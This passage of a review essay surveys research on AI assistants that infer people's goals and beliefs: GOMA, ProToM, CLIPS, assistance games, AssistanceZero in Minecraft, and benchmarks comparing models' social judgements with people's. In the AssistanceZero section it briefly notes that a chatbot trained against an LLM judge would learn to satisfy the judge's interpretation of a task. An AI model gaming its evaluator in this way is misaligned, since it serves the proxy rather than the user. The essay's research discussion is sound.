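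*GOMA* (Goal-Oriented Mental Alignment), by Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), takes a cheaper approach. The human and the robot each see only part of the scene, so either may know something the other needs. The robot keeps a set of guesses about what the human believes, and considers sharing a fact it knows or requesting one that the human probably knows. It scores sharing a fact by how much the human's plan would change on learning it:

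$$R(\text{share}) = D_{KL}(\text{plan after} \,\|\, \text{plan before}) - C$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and C is the penalty for talking. For a request, the robot compares its own plans the same way. If no message scores above zero, it stays silent.

Suppose the human needs a plate and would go to the fridge with probability 0.9 and the coffee table with probability 0.1. If they knew that the plates were on the coffee table, these probabilities would become 0.05 and 0.95. The divergence is about 2.0. Subtracting an invented penalty of 0.5 for speaking leaves a score of about 1.5, so the robot speaks. Telling the human where the wine is would not change their plan and would score −0.5. The robot can therefore ignore most differences between its beliefs and the human's, and correct a false belief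 only when it affects what the human will do.

This score measures how much the plan changes, which may not match how much it improves. Learning that a fork is in the left drawer, not the right, could completely change the human's next move but save only one step. Ying and colleagues call the score a proxy and use it because a remark's effect on the whole task is hard to estimate.

They tested GOMA in VirtualHome and in a version of Overcooked, a cooking game, in which the players work in separate rooms and finished food goes cold. With simulated humans, teams using GOMA had a speed-up of 44.61% in Overcooked and 55.8% in VirtualHome over a human working alone, so much of the gain may come from simply having a helper. The total costs in Overcooked, which also count messages and cold food, better isolate the effect of communication. They averaged 58.06 for GOMA, 65.05 for a silent assistant,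 and 72.0 for one that reported every finished subtask and regularly asked about progress, so badly chosen messages were worse than none.

Twelve people also worked with the assistants in VirtualHome and rated GOMA highest on all four questions. Another of the assistants, the LLM-based CoELA, inferred the human's goal the same way GOMA did but talked only about its own progress. Participants thought only GOMA understood their goal. They also stopped listening to an assistant that kept mentioning irrelevant objects. People may not trust an assistant much more for accurately estimating their goal if they never see it use that estimate.

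*ProToM*, by Bortoletto, Zhou and colleagues (2026), with Ying as a co-author, advises two people who have different goals. It sees the whole scene but can act only by sending messages, such as a suggestion that one player unlock a door for the other. ProToM infers both players' goals by inverse planning, then simulates what would happen with and without each possible message. It scores each message by the expected number of steps saved, averaged over the goals the players might have. It sends the best message only if the saving is large enough and the player probably wouldn't have taken the suggested action anyway. It adds a short explanation, for example that the other player can't reach the key.

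In their 2025 preprint, Bortoletto and colleagues tested ProToM in 20 simulated scenarios in a two-player version of Doors, Keys and Gems and 21 in Overcooked. With ProToM, both players always reached their goals, and the speed-up over playing without advice was 52% in Doors, Keys and Gems and 117% in Overcooked. The best speed-ups with general AI models were 16% in the first game, with o3, and 20% in the second, with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In about a third of the scenarios, one player could not finish without help, so the size of these speed-ups depends partly on the step limit for unaided play.

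Eighteen people then played the kitchen game in pairs. They succeeded every time with ProToM and 66% of the time with GPT-4o, whose advice made them slower than no advice. They could ignore the messages, and did so 5 times with ProToM and 10 times with GPT-4o. GPT-4o was a weak baseline even in 2025, but Bortoletto and colleagues chose it because o3 took an average of 49 seconds per step, too slow for a live game. Advice was useful or necessary in all six scenarios, so the study with people didn't test whether ProToM withholds advice when it isn't needed.

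ProToM's score counts the time saved for the pair as a whole, so one player may have to lose time for the other's benefit. This is already a rule for trading one person's interests against another's, even if it seems harmless in a game. An assistant with one principal doesn't have this problem.

### Goals and values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present CLIPS as an approximate solution to a kind of assistance game, which connects it to a well-known proposal about alignment. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined value alignment as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff. That payoff depends on parameters θ that describe what the human values, and only the human knows θ. Because the payoff is shared, the robot has a reason to find out what the human wants. If it learns that someone wants coffee, for example, it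 should help them get some, not want coffee itself.

The human also has a reason to teach the robot what they prefer. In one of their examples, a human makes two items, which can be paperclips or staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.51, a human acting alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot would take this as a clear preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, and the robot reads this as near indifference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human accepts a slightly worse result at first but raises the total from 46.92 to 51.

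CLIPS leaves most of this out. It fixes a model of the principal in advance, so the assistant faces an ordinary planning problem with a hidden goal. The simulated speaker picks at random among useful things to say, rather than working out which would teach the assistant most. This simplification is reasonable, since exact solutions are usually intractable and people may not act so strategically anyway. But an assistant built this way could fail to recognize when someone is acting inefficiently in order to show it something.

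The bigger restriction is on what θ can be. CLIPS chooses among four gems in the grid and 6 to 12 tasks in the home, and each goal is a state of the world that ends the episode. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat problems with a hidden goal state as a special case of their game, so the claim that CLIPS solves an assistance game is correct, but the game is a very small one. Someone who wants stew on the table may also care whether there is an onion left for tomorrow, or whether the robot wakes the baby, and neither is part of the goal. CLIPS does allow for different action costs in the grid, for example when a principal would rather the robot did the work, but these only cover how to divide a task, which is a small part of what people care about.

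A fixed list of goals also makes the assistant overconfident when the principal wants something that isn't on it, because the probabilities of the listed goals still add up to 1. Suppose two goals start out equally likely and both explain the principal's behaviour badly, with likelihoods of 0.001 and 0.00001. After rescaling, the first has a probability of about 0.99. The assistant would act as if it were nearly certain of that goal, even though the low likelihoods suggest that the list is wrong.

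In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which Ying did not co-write, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise a broader objection that a longer list or a full reward function would not answer. They argue that alignment researchers use "reward" for goals, intentions, desires and values, which are different things. A preference only ranks two options. It rests on reasons and on concepts such as honesty or health, which a person weighs differently in different situations. Sometimes a person can't rank the options at all, as when choosing between a democratic country where they would be poor and a richer one without political freedom. Preferences also change, sometimes because of an addiction or an oppressive environment, which makes it unclear which ones an assistant should serve.

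This objection applies at least as much to the original assistance game, in which θ is fixed and the human knows it from the start. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward function can work for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade one consideration off against another. They propose aligning a general assistant with a standard of good assistance that society would have to agree on. Such an assistant would respect the user's autonomy in hard choices and might refuse to harm others. CLIPS has no such standard and would help with any goal on its list.

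They still allow for the kind of inference that CLIPS performs. A structured model of human decisions could serve as the assistant's theory of mind and give calibrated estimates of what the user wants, while the standard of good assistance would determine how the assistant acts on those estimates. This seems the most defensible reading of the claim to value alignment, since a correct estimate of the goal doesn't settle whether or how the assistant should help.

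### Larger assistance games

CLIPS checks every goal on its list, which becomes impossible as the list grows. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used learning instead of checking every goal. Their assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft without seeing the design, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. They group CLIPS with earlier assistance games that had about ten goals or fewer.

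As the building progresses, a neural network predicts which type of block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. A search procedure then uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions. Keeping prediction separate from action, as CLIPS does, was important. Laidlaw and colleagues trained another assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and this assistant had to learn both together. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

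With a simulated human, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the number of times the human placed or broke a block from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for an AI trained to imitate that expert. Participants also needed fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. When someone removed a block from a wall that the assistant had built too high, it could infer the right height and remove the other extra blocks.

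Laidlaw and colleagues also compared several models of the human builder. Two models trained only to earn reward, one of them roughly Boltzmann-rational, predicted people's actions poorly. These models finished at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while people finished 42%. The most useful model for training assistants combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded building sessions, and finished 44%. The assumption that people plan near-rationally works well in small puzzles, but in a task of this size it seems to need supplementing with data about real behaviour.

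AssistanceZero greatly increases the number of goals an assistant can consider, but it still represents the person's values as an end state, a house in which every correct block is worth the same. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the method to chatbots, with messages as moves and a hidden description of the user's task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the task is complete. They expect this to reward an assistant for asking questions when a request is unclear, because its score would depend on the whole conversation. The goal could also be anything someone can describe in words, although the assistant would then learn to satisfy the judge's interpretation of that description.

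## Testing whether machines understand people as people do

Ying's group has mostly judged its models by how closely they match people's ratings, whereas tests of AI systems usually mark each answer right or wrong against a key. One long-term goal on Ying's website is to evaluate how human-like any machine intelligence is, and an answer key is a poor tool for that if people don't agree with it.

### Answer keys and actual people

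In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish human-level from human-like performance. A human-level system gets as many answers right as people do, while a human-like system also makes similar mistakes and is unsure where people are unsure. They object that many tests are presented as measures of human-likeness but use no data from people. Other tests use people's answers but keep only the majority view, or drop ambiguous questions.

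Many tests of theory of mind rely on the Sally–Anne task, in which someone moves Sally's marble while she is away and a child has to say where she will look for it. This task and its answer are probably in LLMs' training data. The task also covers only a small part of theory of mind. A 2020 review found 220 tasks and measures of theory of mind in psychology.

To check the answer keys, Ying and colleagues took 30 questions from each of nine existing tests of social, moral and common-sense reasoning. They asked 117 people to rate the possible answers on a slider from 0 to 100, and to rate their confidence separately. Over 2,685 trials, people's answers agreed with the key 69.7% of the time on average. Agreement was 88% for simple ethical questions, 82% for BigToM (a set of questions about beliefs and actions) and 53% for ambiguous social stories. It was lowest, at 45%, for judging whether a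 remark is supportive. That is above the 33% or so expected from guessing among the task's three possible answers, although Ying and colleagues call it below chance. Some of the data are thin, with only about four responses to each ambiguous story.

One of the remarks was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The key marks it as unsupportive, but people gave it an average of 69 out of 100, where 100 means definitely supportive. By the key, a model that answered 5 would be right, and models that answered 70 and 100 would be equally wrong, even though 70 nearly matches the human average. The average also doesn't show how much people disagree. If half of a group confidently answers 10 and the other half 90, the average is 50, the same as if everyone were undecided. An assistant would need to treat these two groups differently, because in the first it matters a great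 deal which person it is talking to.

Ying and colleagues therefore recommend collecting answers from people, comparing the range of a model's answers with the range in a population, and recording the gradations and uncertainty in each person's judgement. They also want test designers to start from a psychological theory of the ability being tested, and to use richer tasks that keep ambiguous cases. They don't apply this to fields such as theorem proving, where answers can be correct or incorrect and copying human mistakes wouldn't help.

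### Learning unfamiliar games

Better test questions can still end up in training data. In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) propose testing machines on games whose rules are hidden or change during play. A player has to experiment to build a world model, an internal representation of how the environment works. The games should be easy for ordinary people to learn, and some should include other players whose goals and beliefs the machine has to infer. A game stops being novel once a system has practised it, so they also call for a process that keeps generating new ones.

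Ying and colleagues propose measuring how many attempts a system needs, how it explores and what it has learned about the rules. They tested no models. They concede that a system without any world model might adapt well, and leave that as an open empirical question.

In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested models on adaptations of popular games. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rebuild 100 games from Apple's App Store and the Steam store. People played each version and asked for corrections. Then 106 participants played ten games each, for two minutes per game. The seven AI models tested were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-VL-32B. The game paused every second while the model chose its next moves, and the model could keep written notes.

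The best model scored 8.5% of the human median. This figure is a geometric mean, which gives a lot of weight to complete failures. A model that scored 25% on two thirds of the games and the minimum of 1% on the rest would have a geometric mean of about 8.5%, but an ordinary average of 17%. The actual results were roughly like this, as the models made almost no progress on 30 to 40% of the games and usually scored between 10 and 30% on the others.

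The models did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out the rules. Slow reactions explain little of the gap, since the models scored similarly on puzzles and turn-based games. Most of the games are casual, and Ying and colleagues list more sophisticated social reasoning among the things still to add, so the study is better evidence about planning and learning than about theory of mind. All seven models date from 2025, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

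### Rerunning psychology experiments on models

In September 2026, Wu, Wang and colleagues released *COGGYM*, which tests the match with people more directly. Its more than 50 authors include Ying, Zhi-Xuan, Tenenbaum and Gershman. They converted 258 experiments from 100 papers into a common format and gave them to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. They measured the match by R², the square of the correlation between the model's average answers and people's. A correlation of 0.93 gives an R² of 0.86.

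| | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.30 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.51 | 0.47 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.45 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| People | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The last row is an estimate of how well people's answers predict other people's. Wu and colleagues could calculate it only for experiments with enough individual data. Gemini scored just 0.23 for video on a nearly identical subset.

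The most surprising result is in the text column, where GPT-5.2 matches people's judgements no better than GPT-4o, despite being more than a year newer and far better at mathematics and coding. Wu and colleagues suggest that training favours problems whose answers a computer can check, and graded judgements about blame or belief don't have such answers.

Wu and colleagues argue against another explanation, that models differ from people because they reason better. In the 11 experiments with reported accuracy scores, people averaged 0.79 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.73, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gemini also matched people's answers more closely where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. Eleven experiments is a small sample, but most of the others ask for judgements that have no correct answer, so models can't be more accurate than people on them.

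### Do explicit models still earn their place?

The comparisons that favoured NIPE, LaBToM and CLIPS used LLMs from 2023 and 2024. Whether explicit models of minds are still worth building depends on whether they are meant to get more answers right, match human judgement more closely, or reason in a way that people can inspect.

LLMs have caught up with people most in accuracy. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions covering 46 kinds of theory-of-mind task. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, both from 2025, scored above 80%, and the older kinds of task were nearly solved. GPT-5.1 may have had an advantage because it drafted many of the questions. The models' weak point was working out what another person can perceive. Their median score there was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. But the models had to answer with a letter straight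 away, so the scores probably understate what they can do when they reason first.

Simple prompting can also improve accuracy considerably. In *PICTURE*, Jeon and Lee (2026) told models to write down what a character does and doesn't know before answering. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on BigToM's false-belief questions from 88.6% to 96.5%, without a planner or a formal model of the character. Ying and colleagues found that people agreed with BigToM's answer key only 82% of the time on a sample of its questions. The two samples differ, but a system can evidently score very well against an answer key without answering as people do.

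Some tasks remain hard for LLMs, at least for older ones. In *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026) tested six LLMs on conversations in which someone changes their mind partway through. The models were good at identifying the person's current belief but much worse at recalling the earlier one. The best model, Llama 3.3-70B, answered 63.3% of the questions correctly overall. LaBToM can rate sentences about past beliefs because it keeps a record of them, but a stronger LLM may not need such a record.

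*CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) points out that hand-written goals and rules make it difficult for Bayesian systems to handle open-ended requests. This is a serious weakness outside puzzles. Better LLMs will probably remove any general advantage these systems have in accuracy, though a planner may still be more dependable where the rules and goals are known.

The match with human judgement is improving more slowly. To check that the CogGym versions were faithful, Wu and colleagues reran 15 experiments with 521 new participants. They identify one only as the first experiment in "Ying (2023)". It uses text, so it is most likely the trophy stories from the NIPE paper. On this experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers had a correlation of about 0.84 with the original participants' answers (R² of 0.70), compared with about 0.91 for the new participants. If these are the same stories, Gemini has closed much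 of the gap between GPT-4 (0.66) and NIPE (0.93) without any code written for the task.

Across the 15 experiments, Gemini's R² averaged 0.62, compared with 0.84 for the new participants. Gemini's R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.95, and in three experiments it matched the original participants slightly or clearly better than the new ones did. The average is therefore a poor guide to whether an LLM will judge a particular situation as people would.

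One of the failures is on a problem well suited to inverse planning. Pirates land on an island, walk close by a map without picking it up, and start digging. People infer that the pirates already knew where the treasure was, rating this 82 out of 100 on average. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 28 and GPT-5.2 averaged 36, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 80 to 85 in some runs and 20 to 30 in others. An inverse planner would infer that the pirates knew, because otherwise they would have taken the map, which required almost no effort. Wu and colleagues chose this example because the models did badly on it. In an experiment from the same study, Gemini's R² was 0.84, close to the new participants' 0.89.

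Better LLMs, perhaps trained on people's graded answers, could remove this second advantage too. That would matter more for cognitive science than for assistants, which don't need to agree with other observers.

The third advantage, reasoning that people can inspect, remains even when an LLM's answers improve. In the novel-games proposal, Ying and colleagues note that people can read a world model directly if it is a program, but they have to study a neural network indirectly, for example by analysing its internal activity or asking it questions. The network's own explanations may be unreliable. In one run of the pirate example, GPT-5.2 wrote that the pirates had made a detour to get the map, but they hadn't.

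An explicit model also keeps its predictions and inferences consistent, because it infers goals by running the same planner that predicts actions. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) describes a way to test an LLM for this consistency. The LLM first predicts what people with various beliefs and desires will do, then infers beliefs and desires from actions. Bayes' rule determines what those inferences should be, given the predictions. A more lenient version checks only whether the inferred mental state would lead the LLM to predict the action it was meant to explain. GPT-4o did not do well, but it is an old model and newer ones may be more consistent.

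Systems without a hand-written planner can also be inspected. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Oguntola and colleagues in which training a neural network to represent beliefs and intentions explicitly made it easier to interpret and more accurate. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that helps a person build a structure. The robot and the person see the target structure from different viewpoints, so the robot has to infer the person's view. For each possible view, an LLM predicts what the person would do and compares this with what they did. The system turns the results into a probability for each view, which its planner and conversation module both use.

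In this kind of design, an engineer can see that the robot is pursuing the wrong goal and which observation misled it, but not why the LLM rated an action as likely. Stronger LLMs may make such hybrids more common, since they can also write the goals and rules that researchers used to supply, as Gemini did for LIRAS. The case for explicit models then depends mainly on whether people need to check and correct an assistant's assumptions about their goals and beliefs, and much less on whether LLMs can pass tests of theory of mind.

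### Does an assistant need to think like a person?

An assistant might be safe and useful without thinking as people do. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) gives this objection some support. It distinguishes predicting what someone will do from planning how to change what they think and, according to its title, LLMs can persuade people without the second ability.

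Ying and colleagues concede that weather forecasting and protein structure prediction don't require human-like systems, and that some human biases, such as racial prejudice, should not be copied. Their main reply to the objection is that people can more easily predict and work with a partner that reasons roughly as they do. They add that simulations of people need human-like behaviour, and that questions about humour or morality often have no standard except what people think. They leave open which applications would benefit most.

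Only the point about prediction is a reason for the assistant itself to think like a person. It is not conclusive, because people can also learn to predict a machine that behaves consistently in its own way. The other two points require a system that knows how people think, which is a different ability. A kitchen assistant needs to expect that a tired cook may forget the oven, but it doesn't need to be forgetful itself. In CogGym, for example, when Wu and colleagues repeatedly gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same question, its answers varied only 38% as much as people's. When they asked it to estimate how a group of people would respond, its estimates were much closer to the real spread of people's answers.
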